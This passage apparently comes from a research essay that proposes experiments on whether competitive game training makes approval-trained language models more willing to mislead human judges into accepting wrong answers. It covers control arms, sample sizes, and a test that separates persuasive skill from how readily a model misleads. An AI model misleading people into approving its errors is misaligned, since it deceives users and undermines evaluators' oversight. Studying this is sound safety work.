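In the same invented table, replacing approval training with games lowers the rate from 25% to 16%, so the added risk is −9 percentage points. A company that replaces approval training with games and a company that adds games to its existing training could therefore run the same experiment and reach opposite conclusions about whether competition is dangerous.

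The cooperative arm shows whether the opponent's conflicting interests matter. Suppose that competition and approval training together give 40%, while cooperation and approval training give 28%. Practice in negotiating then accounts for 3 of the 15 added points, and conflict between the players for the other 12. If the cooperative arm reached 38% instead, conflict would account for only 2 points, and developers would have nearly as much reason to worry about cooperative games.

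A large effect would be much easier to detect than a small one. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 25% to 40%, the researchers would need people to judge about 150 wrong answers from each of the two copies. For a rise from 25% to 27%, they would need about 7,500 from each. With 1,000 from each, a measured difference of 2 points would be compatible with a true change anywhere from a fall of 2 points to a rise of 6. A small study could therefore detect a large effect of competition but could not establish that the effect is small. These figures assume independent judgements and no variation between training runs, so the researchers would also need several runs of each arm.

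A second test could separate how well a model misleads people from how often it tries. The researchers would assign each copy a wrong answer to defend, as Arnesen and colleagues did with their consultants, and count how often people accept it. This would measure skill, while the main test also reflects how the model behaves when nobody tells it to argue for something false. Suppose people accept 30% of the assigned wrong answers from both the approval-trained copy and the copy that also had competitive training, but they approve the second copy's mistakes more often when no answer is assigned. Competitive training would then have made the model mislead people more readily, but not more skillfully.

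Finally, the order of the two kinds of training may matter, since competitive training might undo some of the approval training if it comes last. Running the arm with both kinds of training in each order would show whether a developer can make competitive training safer by doing it first.
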